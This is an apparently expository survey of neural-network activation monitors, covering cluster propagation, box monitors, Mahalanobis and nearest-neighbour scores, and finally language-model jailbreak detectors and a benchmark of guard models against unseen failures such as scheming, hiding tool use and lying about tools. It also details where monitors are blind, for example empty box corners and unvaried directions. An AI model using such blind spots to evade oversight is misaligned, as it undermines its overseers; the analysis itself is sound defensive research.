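|---|---|---|
| (11/18, 29/18) | (−7/18, 29/18) | 1/2 |
| (25/18, 43/18) | (7/18, 43/18) | 1/2 |

In high dimensions, cluster centres require far fewer numbers than a grid. A grid with m intervals in each of d dimensions needs m^d probabilities, while K centres need K(d + 1) numbers. For the 3,584-dimensional activations of Gemma-2-9B, 10,000 centres take about 36 million numbers, or 72 megabytes at two bytes each. A grid with only two intervals per dimension would have about 10^1079 cells. However, a full grid has a cell for every possible input, while the centres describe only the data used to fit them.

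The proposal remains theoretical. All its worked examples have one or two dimensions, and none uses a trained network. An alternative in the proposal fits a smooth density function to the data, but its rule for moving the density through a layer needs the layer's inverse, which a ReLU doesn't have.

### What a layer does to a centre

For a linear layer, f(x) = Wx + b, the method gets the means exactly right. The average of Wxᵢ + b over a cluster is W times the average of the xᵢ, plus b, which is the layer's output at the cluster's mean.

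Zhang and Wiklicky nevertheless remark that the two moved centres are not where one would intuitively put them, and attribute this to a change in density. But a linear map scales every area by the same factor, so the probability is still evenly spread. A better explanation is that the old clusters no longer suit the new shape. The layer turns the hexagon into one that is 4 wide and 2 high. Rerunning k-means would split it into left and right halves, with centres at (−7/9, 2) and (7/9, 2). The mean squared distance from a point to its centre would be 0.51, compared with 0.81 for the moved clusters.

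A ReLU does not even map a cluster's mean to the mean of its members' outputs. For example, a cluster containing −1 and +1 has mean 0, and the ReLU of 0 is 0. But the ReLU maps the two members to 0 and 1, whose mean is 0.5. There is no error if all members are positive or all are negative. Otherwise, the centre's output is always lower than the mean of the members' outputs.

The hexagon shows how large the error can be. After the matrix is applied, the second coordinate is always positive, so a ReLU doesn't affect it, while the first coordinate ranges from −2 to 2. Applying the ReLU to the centres moves them to (0, 29/18) and (7/18, 43/18), so the average of their first coordinates is 7/36, or about 0.19. The true average is 7/18, twice as much.

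A third of the values in each cluster lie on the opposite side of zero from its centre, so the means don't show the positive values in the first cluster or the negative ones in the second. The fresh k-means centres would have given the right answer here, since the border between those clusters is at zero.

Clustering again before every ReLU is not a general solution. The result is exact only if each cluster lies on one side of zero for every neuron in the layer. With 3,584 neurons, there can be 2^3584 combinations of sides, as many as the cells of the coarsest grid. Sound methods have the same difficulty but account for the error. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that a zonotope represents a ReLU exactly when the neuron's input has a fixed sign, and that the analysis enlarges the zonotope when the input can cross zero. A cluster centre alone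 does not show whether the cluster crosses zero.

### Keeping the spread

The centres fail here because they don't record how far the members of a cluster lie from the mean. Zhang and Wiklicky also describe a version that keeps this information by fitting a Gaussian mixture, in which each cluster has a centre, a weight and a covariance matrix Σ that records its spread in every direction. A linear layer with matrix W turns Σ into WΣWᵀ. Their example doesn't follow this formula, because it leaves both variances at 1/81 when the first should grow to 5/81. The formula also covers only linear layers, and covariance matrices are large. In 3,584 dimensions each has 6.4 million distinct entries, so 10,000 of them would take up 128 gigabytes, not much less than the 179 gigabytes for 25 million raw activations.

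Storing a single radius requires far fewer resources. If every member of a cluster lies within r of the centre, and the layer stretches distances by a factor of at most L, then every output lies within L × r of the centre's output. Without a radius or similar measure, the method provides no bound on its error.

*Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar bound for the whole distribution. In its simplest form, the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other. The Wasserstein distance between the true output distribution and the one calculated from the centres is at most L times the average distance from a point to its centre. For the cluster of −1 and +1, the bound is 1 and the actual distance is 0.5.

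They also compared spacing the points evenly with placing them where the probability is concentrated, as clustering does. With 1,000 points, concentrating them this way lowered the error bound on their test function from 0.017 to 0.009 in one dimension and from 0.62 to 0.21 in four. The improvement was greater in four dimensions, but the bound was still far larger there than in one. Their largest example was a network layer with 10 dimensions.

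Bounds can also become useless over many steps, because the stretching factors multiply. In a standard control problem where a car has to climb a hill, the simple bound reached 99 after ten steps and 10^14 after fifty, while the difference estimated from samples stayed below 0.08. A bound that uses local stretching factors stayed near 3. A similar problem can occur in a deep network, where each layer stretches the errors from the previous one.

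Other recent methods calculate guaranteed limits on probabilities directly. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a range that is certain to contain the probability of a safe output. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) starts from an earlier method whose guaranteed limits tend to be too wide.

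An older experiment, *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017), added a radius to k-means clusters. It clustered labelled inputs and kept splitting any cluster with mixed labels until each had only one label. Each cluster's radius was the average distance of its members from the centre. *DeepSafe* then used the verifier Reluplex to try to prove that the network assigns the same label to every point within that radius, including untested points.

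On a five-input collision-avoidance network for drones, Reluplex proved 18 of the 40 densest clusters safe, with a limit of 12 hours per cluster. Reluplex cannot handle Euclidean distance, so Gopinath and colleagues checked only a diamond-shaped region inside each sphere, which in five dimensions fills about 5 per cent of the sphere's volume. On a handwritten-digit network with 784 inputs, they tried the ten densest clusters and proved none of them fully safe. In eight of the ten, Reluplex found a counterexample for every wrong label.

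## Boxes around clusters as runtime monitors

*DeepSafe* tried to prove in advance that a network labels every point near a cluster correctly. A runtime monitor only checks each input as it arrives, which is easier. A warning doesn't prove that the network is wrong, but the check is fast and needs no verifier. The simplest monitors of this kind only record which values each neuron took during training.

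### On/off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded even less. For each ReLU neuron in a layer near the output, they recorded a 1 if its value was positive and a 0 otherwise. For each class, they stored the patterns of all training images that the network had classified correctly. The monitor warns if a new image's pattern is not among those stored for the predicted class. This amounts to a grid that divides each neuron's range into two intervals at zero and stores only the occupied cells.

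Matching activations against stored patterns has the usual weakness of a grid, because similar activations often fall into different cells. In a network that recognises German traffic signs, a monitor for the stop sign used 21 of the 84 neurons in a layer. It flagged 32.92 per cent of the validation images, although the network misclassified only 3.27 per cent. To reduce these warnings, a looser version also accepted patterns that differ from a stored one in a few neurons. The number of differing neurons is called the Hamming distance, so 0110 and 0101 are at distance 2. Allowing a distance of 3 cut the warnings to 4.58 per cent of images and raised the share of warnings where the network was actually wrong from 10.13 to 54.54 per cent.

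A more tolerant monitor also misses more errors. On handwritten digits, the network misclassified 1.19 per cent of the validation images. With no tolerance, the monitor flagged 7.66 per cent of the images. The network had misclassified 10.70 per cent of those, so the monitor caught about 69 per cent of all errors. With a tolerance distance of 2, it flagged 0.6 per cent and caught about 16 per cent of the errors.

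Cheng and colleagues stored the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that tests one bit at a time and merges branches that continue identically. Looking up a pattern takes at most one step per neuron, but the diagram can become very large, and they put the practical limit at around 200 neurons. The patterns themselves take little memory, since 60,000 patterns of 84 bits fit into 630 kilobytes. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a newer approach that drops the diagram and counts differing bits directly. This avoids the memory limit, but the monitor may have to compare a new pattern with every stored one.

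### A minimum and a maximum for every neuron

An on/off pattern does not show how strongly a neuron responds. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) record the range of each neuron's values instead. To build the monitor, they run the network on the training data, collect the activations of correctly classified images at a chosen layer, and sort them by class. They then cluster each class with k-means, adding one cluster at a time until another cluster reduces the sum of squared distances by less than a fraction τ (0.07 in most of their experiments). For each cluster, they store a box defined by the lowest and highest value of each neuron.

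When a new input arrives, the network predicts a class and the monitor checks the boxes of that class. If the activation lies inside at least one box, the monitor accepts the prediction. Otherwise it outputs "do not know". The paper's small example has two neurons, two classes and one cluster per class.

| Class | Training activations | Limits for neuron 1 | Limits for neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
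| A | (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39) | 0 to 0.04 | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| B | (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48), (0.52, 0.48) | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.51 |

Suppose the network assigns a new input to class A. The monitor accepts the activation (0.01, 0.35). It rejects (0.05, 0.30), even though a training activation lies only 0.01 away. It accepts (0.04, 0.39), which is in a corner of the box, even though the nearest training activation is four times as far away. Both kinds of mistake become more serious as the number of neurons grows.

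A box for a layer of d neurons is stored as 2d numbers, however many training images it covers, and checking whether an activation falls inside it takes at most 2d comparisons. For the 3,584-dimensional activations of Gemma-2-9B, a box would fill 14 kilobytes at two bytes per number, twice as much as a centroid. The Boolean monitor needs much more memory and time. Henzinger and colleagues could build it for a layer of 40 neurons, but at 84 neurons it ran out of memory on a limit of 8 gigabytes. On the handwritten digits, it took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check 10,000 images. Boxes on four layers took 159 seconds for the clustering, 8 seconds to build and 2 seconds to check the images.

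The rule for adding clusters may also stop too early in large layers. If a class's activations follow a normal distribution with the same spread in all d directions, splitting them into two clusters removes 64 per cent of the variance in one direction, which is 0.64/d of the total. With 40 neurons this is 1.6 per cent, well below the 7 per cent threshold, so the whole class gets a single box. The rule adds clusters only if a class has distinct groups or varies in just a few directions.

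To test the monitor, they trained networks on some of the classes in four image collections, then showed them images from the remaining classes. They mainly compared it with a threshold on the network's own confidence, which did poorly when the network had been trained on few classes. Monitoring several layers and warning if any looked unusual helped most in the same situation. They also tried octagons, which add limits for every pair of neurons. An octagon monitor on one layer took 121 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for boxes on four layers, and it missed more images from the new classes and raised more false warnings. Because the octagon monitor used only one layer, the comparison is stronger evidence that octagons are slower than that they are worse at detecting new classes.

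### The two propositions

Henzinger and colleagues state two guarantees. The first is that the monitor accepts every input used to build it, because each box contains its own training activations. The second applies once the boxes have converged, meaning that no further input from a known class would widen them. The monitor then accepts every correct prediction, so if it rejects a prediction, the input does not belong to the predicted class.

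The second guarantee follows almost directly from the definition, because a correctly classified input outside the boxes would have widened them. But nobody can confirm convergence from a finite sample, because the definition covers every input that could ever belong to a known class. If 10,000 new inputs in a row leave the boxes unchanged, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs would widen them. Pixels have a limited range, so a final set of boxes does exist, but it may depend on images that occur once in a billion inputs.

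Henzinger and colleagues simulated convergence by widening the boxes to include the test images of the known classes, then ran the monitor on those same images. The false warnings disappeared, as the first guarantee implies, but this doesn't show how common they would be on new images. A more informative result was that detection of unknown classes often barely declined, so the wider boxes still excluded most of the unknown-class images that the original boxes had excluded. Neither guarantee covers the inputs that the monitor accepts, and an unfamiliar image can land inside even a converged box.

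### Cutting a box into cells

The threshold τ determines how tight the boxes are, but Henzinger and colleagues do not explain how to choose it. In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) therefore try to measure how much empty space the clustering removes. They draw one large box around all n activations of a class and cut each of its d dimensions into n equal intervals, which gives n^d cells. Coverage is the share of these cells that the smaller cluster boxes touch.

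In their example, five activations lie in a box that runs from 0.1 to 1.0 in one dimension and from 0.2 to 1.0 in the other. With five activations, each side is divided into five equal intervals, which gives 25 cells. One cluster box runs from 0.1 to 0.2 and from 0.5 to 1.0, and touches 4 cells. The other runs from 0.6 to 1.0 and from 0.2 to 0.3, and touches 3. The coverage is 7/25, or 0.28, so clustering has removed 72 per cent of the original box's cells.

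The number of cells a box touches is the product of the number of intervals it spans along each side, so there is no need to list the cells. Overlaps between boxes are harder to account for, but the total coverage can be bounded. Adding up the coverage of all the boxes gives an upper bound, and subtracting the overlap of every pair from that sum gives a lower bound. The two bounds differed by less than 0.1 per cent at the ten-neuron output layer of a digit classifier.

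The measure becomes useless in large layers. Suppose each cluster box spans 80 per cent of the large box along every side. Its coverage is 0.64 with two neurons, 0.11 with ten, 0.0001 with 40 and about 10^−50 with 512. A box that looks almost as loose as the original then appears to remove nearly all the empty space. Values this small mostly reflect the number of neurons, so they cannot guide the choice of τ.

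Wu and colleagues also built boxes around the activations of misclassified training images. If a new activation lies in both kinds of box, the monitor outputs "uncertainty" instead of accepting or rejecting. In principle, this is a useful warning that the boxes are too loose or that the network doesn't separate the classes well. But their network classified 99.76 per cent of the 60,000 training digits correctly, which left 144 errors, or about 14 per class, for building the second kind of box.

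They tried 12 values of τ for ten classes and four layers, using pictures of clothing as the unknown inputs. Most monitors raised few false alarms but missed many of the clothing pictures, and smaller clusters often helped. The best value of τ differed between classes. The best layer differed between data sets, and they found no general rule for choosing it. They warn that a very small τ can leave clusters of one activation, whose boxes contain only that activation.

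### Why ordinary inputs leave the box

Smaller clusters have a cost that grows with the number of neurons. Take one neuron whose values vary continuously, and a box around 1,000 training activations. With a new ordinary input there are 1,001 values, and each is equally likely to be the largest. The new value is therefore the largest with probability 1/1001 and the smallest with probability 1/1001, so it stays within the limits with probability 999/1001. This is true whatever the distribution of the values. For 512 independent neurons, the chance that every value stays within its limits is

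(999/1001)^512 ≈ 0.36.

The monitor would raise a false alarm for 64 per cent of ordinary inputs. With n training activations and d neurons, the chance that an ordinary input falls inside the box is roughly e^(−2d/n).

| Neurons | Chance of staying inside, 1,000 training activations | Chance of staying inside, 100,000 training activations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.9998 |
| 40 | 0.92 | 0.999 |
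| 512 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| 3,584 | 0.0008 | 0.93 |

Dividing the 1,000 activations into ten clusters of 100 lowers the chance that an ordinary input fits into its own cluster's box to about 4 in 100,000. This is probably why Henzinger and colleagues had trouble with the traffic signs. They had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, so they had to raise τ to 0.3, which gives fewer clusters, and enlarge every box by 10 per cent.

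Real neurons are correlated, so an input that exceeds one limit tends to exceed several, and more inputs exceed none. The lower limit after a ReLU is also often zero, and no value can fall below that. If all 512 neurons had a lower limit of zero, the chance of an input staying inside the box would rise from 0.36 to 0.60. A real monitor's false-alarm rate may therefore be well below 64 per cent, but it still grows with every neuron that adds new information.

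The box also accepts activations that look nothing like the training data. Suppose the 512 values are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary activations then lie about 22.6 from the centre, with very little variation. A box built from 1,000 samples extends about 3.24 either side of the centre in each dimension, so its corners are about 73 from the centre. The monitor would accept an activation just inside a corner, more than three times as far out as any ordinary one, even though it rejects most ordinary activations.

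Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, looked for such corners in monitors for digits and traffic signs. A set of k boxes over d neurons has k × 2^d corners, so almost all of them are empty in a large layer. They used binary decision diagrams to find empty corners that differ from all the training data in many neurons, and the network gave overconfident predictions there. They then retrained the layers after the monitored one to give low confidence in those corners. The earlier layers stayed fixed, so the boxes remained valid. The monitor still accepts the corners, and a single box over 512 neurons has 2^512 of them, too many to cover by retraining.

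### Counting exceeded limits

A monitor could raise fewer false alarms by warning at five exceeded limits instead of one. An ordinary input exceeds 512 × 2/1001 limits on average, or about one, whether or not the neurons are independent. If they are independent, this change would cut the false-alarm rate from 64 to 0.4 per cent.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of count as its score. Its method, BBAS, also separates two steps that earlier box monitors combined. It clusters the training images using a compact description, then draws the boxes using a much richer one. This works because clustering only has to decide which images belong together, and finding the minimum and maximum of each extra variable afterward takes very little computation.

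BBAS is designed mainly for convolutional networks, which apply each filter at many positions in an image. The values one filter produces make up a channel. For every channel of the chosen layers, BBAS records the lowest value, the highest value and the fraction of positions with a positive value. A layer with 512 channels thus contributes 1,536 variables. BBAS also includes the activation of the last layer before the output. It scales that activation and the vectors of minima and maxima to length one.

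BBAS clusters images using only the fractions of positive positions, a softened form of the on/off patterns, and compares them by Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences. It clusters each class separately by complete linkage, which starts with every image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose farthest members are closest together. Single linkage, which *HOLE* reproduces, instead merges the two clusters whose nearest members are closest, and can produce long chains. A box around a long diagonal chain would be mostly empty, so complete linkage suits boxes better.

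The number of clusters is the square root of the number of images in the class. The CIFAR-10 dataset has 5,000 training photographs per class, which gives 70 clusters of about 71 photographs. By the reasoning above, each value from a new photograph has a chance of roughly 2/72, or 3 per cent, of falling outside its cluster's limits. With 1,000 variables, an ordinary photograph would have about 28 values outside their limits, so a monitor that rejects a photograph for any such value would reject nearly all of them. Counting the values outside their limits can still work, provided unusual photographs have many more of them.

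For an input x and a class k, the score is

AS(x, k) = the smallest number of limits that x exceeds in any box of class k.

Another version adds up how far each value lies beyond its limit. Both versions normally use the limits of the class that the network predicts. That class may be a poor choice when the network is unsure, so an aggregated version computes the score for every class and averages the scores, weighted by the network's predicted probabilities. For example, the activation (0.20, 0.42) lies outside two limits of each class in the table of Henzinger and colleagues. The distances are 0.16 and 0.03 for class A, which add up to 0.19, and 0.10 and 0.03 for class B, which add up to 0.13. If the network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, the aggregated distance is 0.7 × 0.19 + 0.3 × 0.13, or 0.172.

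None of these versions solves the problem with the corners. The activation (0.04, 0.39) still scores zero for class A. Tighter clusters shrink the boxes, which brings the corners closer to the data, but any activation inside a box still counts as completely normal.

### Comparison with Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores

Yahiaoui and colleagues tested BBAS on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for detecting out-of-distribution images. OpenOOD uses trained networks for four image collections and mixes their ordinary test images with images from other sources. The "far" tests use clearly different material, such as digits or textures, while the "near" tests use photographs of similar subjects. The main competing methods were Mahalanobis scores, which measure the distance to class averages after adjusting for spread, and a nearest-neighbour score, which measures the distance to stored training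 activations.

Each entry below gives the AUROC, then the share of ordinary images the monitor flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of the unusual ones.

| Test | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | BBAS count | BBAS count, aggregated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.897 / 32% | 0.922 / 25% | 0.930 / 24% | 0.945 / 20% | 0.945 / 20% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.694 / 72% | 0.829 / 53% | 0.824 / 54% | 0.880 / 41% | 0.887 / 42% |
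| ImageNet-200, far | 0.747 / 62% | 0.881 / 32% | 0.932 / 27% | 0.915 / 33% | 0.948 / 23% |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 0.743 / 63% | 0.864 / 41% | 0.902 / 34% | 0.918 / 35% | 0.951 / 22% |
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.842 / 50% | 0.898 / 39% | 0.906 / 34% | 0.907 / 34% | 0.907 / 34% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.587 / 84% | 0.802 / 55% | 0.802 / 61% | 0.775 / 61% | 0.800 / 58% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 0.619 / 79% | 0.826 / 54% | 0.816 / 60% | 0.799 / 64% | 0.836 / 58% |
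| ImageNet-1K, near | 0.554 / 85% | 0.770 / 65% | 0.711 / 71% | 0.755 / 72% | 0.786 / 66% |

The aggregated count has the highest AUROC of these scores in seven of the eight tests. On three of the four near tests, however, the relative Mahalanobis score, a refinement of the original, flags fewer ordinary images by mistake. Methods that do not rely on distances can also outperform the count. SCALE, which adjusts activations before the network computes its output, reaches an AUROC of 0.965 and a false-alarm rate of 17 per cent on the far ImageNet-1K test.

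The boxes may not explain all of the improvement. The aggregated score uses the network's predicted probabilities, which the nearest-neighbour score ignores, and on ImageNet-200 the method beats nearest neighbours only with this aggregation. BBAS also uses variables from convolutional layers. When Yahiaoui and colleagues restricted it to the last layer before the output, its far scores were 0.925 on CIFAR-10 and 0.835 on CIFAR-100, close to the nearest-neighbour scores of 0.930 and 0.824. Most of the improvement on CIFAR therefore came from the extra variables. A nearest-neighbour search over the same variables would show whether the boxes add anything, but Yahiaoui and colleagues did not report one.

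Boxes save storage. For CIFAR-10, BBAS stores 700 boxes, or 1,400 numbers per variable, while a nearest-neighbour score that keeps every training image needs 50,000. Building the monitor for CIFAR-100 took 60 seconds, with 46 spent running the network, 14 on clustering and less than a tenth of a second on finding the limits.

The other ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, show a trade-off between near and far detection. Using four convolutional layers instead of none raised the far AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.835 to 0.899 but lowered the near AUROC from 0.796 to 0.762. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which distinguish a digit from a photograph but not one kind of photograph from another. Using only the fraction of positive positions gave the best far result on CIFAR-10, 0.958, and the worst near result on CIFAR-100, 0.721. Using all the variables was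 a compromise between near and far detection.

The choice of clustering mattered less, changing the AUROC by at most about 0.014. Complete linkage did better than k-means. More clusters helped on CIFAR-10 but slightly worsened near detection on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class. This fits the calculation above, because limits from a cluster of about 20 images are very unreliable.

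Yahiaoui and colleagues also applied BBAS to two vision transformers, using only the output of the last block. On the near tests, the aggregated count reached 0.823 and 0.830, while the best competing methods reached 0.801 and 0.790. On the far tests, it performed about as well as they did. Both networks classify images, and the method needs a limited number of classes to build boxes for. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, which don't divide obviously into a small set of classes.

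### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Even the best result in the comparison involves many false alarms. If one image in 1,000 is unusual, a monitor that flags 20 per cent of ordinary images raises about 200 false alarms for each unusual image it catches. An independent benchmark, *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021), tested three monitors, one of which watched a hidden layer, on 79 data sets and found them no more accurate than a random monitor. A later survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), concludes that results vary widely and that researchers have not agreed on which layers or techniques to use.

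Part of the disagreement is about what a monitor should detect. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a box monitor for a network that locates runways in images from landing aircraft. They argue that a monitor of activations should be judged by whether it catches the network's errors. Judging monitors by whether they flag unfamiliar images can produce a different ranking, because a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka measured errors directly in 2018. OpenOOD scores monitors on flagging unfamiliar images, including any that the network would have classified correctly, so an AUROC of 0.95 there does not measure how many wrong answers the boxes would catch.

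## Detecting unusual inputs by distance to stored activations

Box monitors store only the extremes of the training activations, which is less than their two usual alternatives store. The Mahalanobis score stores each class's average activation and a description of the spread around it, and the nearest-neighbour score stores the activations themselves. Yahiaoui and colleagues describe boxes as a middle way between the two scores. Researchers developed both scores on image classifiers and later applied them to language models, with less consistent results.

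### Class means and a shared covariance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the activations f(x) that a trained classifier produces at one layer and average them within each class c to get a mean μ_c. They then subtract from every training activation the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from the remainders of all classes together. The squared distance from a new input x to class c is

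d²(x, c) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

and the score is the smallest of these distances over all classes.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each squared difference by the variance of the training data in that direction, so a difference of one unit counts for more where ordinary activations vary less. The score assumes that every class follows a normal distribution of the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that such distributions imply class probabilities of the same form as the softmax output of most classifiers, but a classifier can have that form without its activations being normally distributed.

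In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had to detect photographs of house numbers. The plain Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.939 and caught 55 per cent of the house numbers while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of ordinary photographs. The network's confidence reached 0.899 and caught 32 per cent. Shifting each input slightly towards its nearest class mean before scoring it, and combining the scores of several layers, raised the Mahalanobis figures to 0.991 and 96 per cent. According to *Igeood* (2022), the weights for combining layers come from a classifier trained on both ordinary and unusual examples, so some information about the unusual inputs was available in advance. Lee and colleagues found that tuning on ordinary data alone also works.

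Class labels may not be necessary. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that a version without them detects unusual images about as well. This matters for language models, which have no obvious classes. A monitor with a single mean for the 3,584-dimensional activations of Gemma-2-9B needs only 13 megabytes, regardless of how much training data it summarises.

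The covariance matrix Σ is also the method's weak point. A sample of 1,000 activations leaves at least 2,584 of the 3,584 directions with no variance, so Σ has no inverse. *Igeood* notes that this happens often and uses a pseudo-inverse instead. The pseudo-inverse ignores the directions with no variance, so an activation that differs from the training data only in those directions scores as normal.

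The training activations must far outnumber the dimensions for the distances to be reliable. For n normally distributed activations in d dimensions, the average squared distance of the training activations is d, but that of new ordinary activations is about d × n/(n − d − 1). With 5,000 activations of Gemma-2-9B, the average squared distance is 3.5 times as large for new activations as for the training ones, so a threshold set on the training data would reject nearly every new input, including ordinary ones. With 100,000 activations, the difference is only 4 per cent. *TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak detector for language models, reduces the problem by keeping only the directions of greatest variance and by shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance matrix towards a simpler one.

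### Distance to the k-th neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, make no assumption about the shape of a class. They scale every training activation to length one and store it. For a new input with scaled activation z, the score is

r_k = ‖z − z₍k₎‖,

where z₍k₎ is the k-th closest stored activation. The monitor warns if r_k exceeds a threshold that 95 per cent of ordinary inputs stay below. With k above 1, a single stray training activation cannot make its surroundings look normal.

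A small example shows how the two scores differ. Class A has the training activations (−3, 1), (−3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1), and class B has the same four points moved up by 10. The class means are (0, 0) and (0, 10). The shared variance is 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, so the squared Mahalanobis distance from (u, v) to class A is u²/9 + v². The table uses k = 2 and activations that are not scaled to length one.

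| New activation | Squared Mahalanobis distance to nearest class | Distance to second-nearest training activation |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3.16 |
| (6, 0) | 4 | 3.16 |
| (3, 3) | 10 | 4 |

The point (3, 3) is closer to the mean of class A than (6, 0) is, but the Mahalanobis score marks it as much more unusual because the class hardly varies vertically. However, the score also marks (0, 0) as the most ordinary point, although no training activation lies within 3 units of it. The nearest-neighbour score avoids this mistake. Real classes can have such gaps, and Sun and colleagues confirmed with a statistical test that the activations in their classes were not normally distributed.

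On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the nearest-neighbour score reached an average AUROC of 0.844, while the Mahalanobis score reached 0.555, little better than guessing. When thresholds were set to accept 95 per cent of ordinary photographs, the nearest-neighbour score also accepted 55 per cent of the unusual ones, and the Mahalanobis score 87 per cent. With a network trained to give images of the same class similar activations, the nearest-neighbour score reached 0.909 and a Mahalanobis score reached 0.801. On that network, omitting the step that scales activations to length one raised the share of unusual images accepted by 61 percentage points. Ordinary images tend to produce longer activations, and long vectors can lie far apart even when they point in similar directions.

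The stored activations take up memory and take time to search. Storing 2,048 numbers for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs takes about 5 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Searching all of them added 3.3 milliseconds to the 7 milliseconds the network took to run. The method detected unusual images equally well with a random 1 per cent of the photographs and k reduced from 1,000 to 10. An exact search through the 179 gigabytes of activations from Gemma-2-9B would take about 90 billion multiplications.

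Sampling makes this computationally feasible, but a large k can also make the monitor flag legitimate inputs of a rare kind. If k is 1,000 and the store holds only 300 examples of that kind, the k-th neighbour always belongs to a different kind and may be far away.

### Which tokens and which layers

A monitor for a language model has to select or combine the activations of many tokens and layers. The simplest method is to average over the tokens. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested this on PEGASUS, a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. They used activations from its encoder, the part that reads the input. Each entry below gives the AUROC, then the share of unusual texts accepted when the threshold accepts 95 per cent of ordinary ones.

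| Unusual texts | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.690 / 92% | 0.543 / 99% | 0.975 / 13% |
| Newsroom (news) | 0.864 / 64% | 0.738 / 88% | 0.985 / 6% |
| Reddit posts | 0.986 / 2% | 0.945 / 51% | 0.999 / 0% |
| SAMSum (chat dialogues) | 0.998 / 0% | 0.988 / 3% | 0.998 / 0% |

Both older scores detect chat dialogues easily but do badly on news from another publisher. Neither score is better in general. The Mahalanobis score does better in every row of the table, the opposite of the ImageNet result, but nearest neighbours did slightly better on average on the activations of the generated summaries, with 0.885 against 0.860.

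Hofmann and colleagues attribute the problem to averaging the token activations. If every ordinary text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and every unusual text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1), both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. Their method, AP-OOD, instead learns a set of directions and, for each one, takes a weighted average that gives the most weight to the tokens pointing most strongly in that direction. With equal weights and one direction per dimension, it reduces to the Mahalanobis score.

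*VLA-FAIL* (2026), which monitors models that control robots, avoids averaging in a simpler way. It computes a separate Mahalanobis distance for each token position just before the last layer and takes the largest.

Other detectors use different tokens and layers. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) averages the activations of all tokens at the second-to-last layer. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) uses the last token of the prompt at every layer, with a store of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. *TrajGuard* selects eight layers. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) uses evenly spaced layers, takes a vote among the nearest stored examples at each one, and gives more weight to layers that separate the two classes well. The last three methods need labelled examples of bad prompts, so they are closer to classifiers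 than to detectors of unusual inputs.

### Failures that a guard model has not seen

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether distance helps detect unforeseen misbehaviour. They trained a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that excluded seven kinds of failure. They then fitted one normal distribution to its final-layer activations on safe conversations, and added a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from that distribution to the guard's score. The table gives the share of each kind of failure they caught with a guard based on Gemma 2 9B, at a threshold that flags 1 per cent of ordinary safe conversations.

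| Failure | Guard alone | Guard plus Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hiding tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% |

The distance score improves detection unevenly, and three kinds of failure remain almost undetectable. Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard's activations lose distinctions that its training did not require. Activations from ordinary conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe, and the distance score helped most with failures far from that line.

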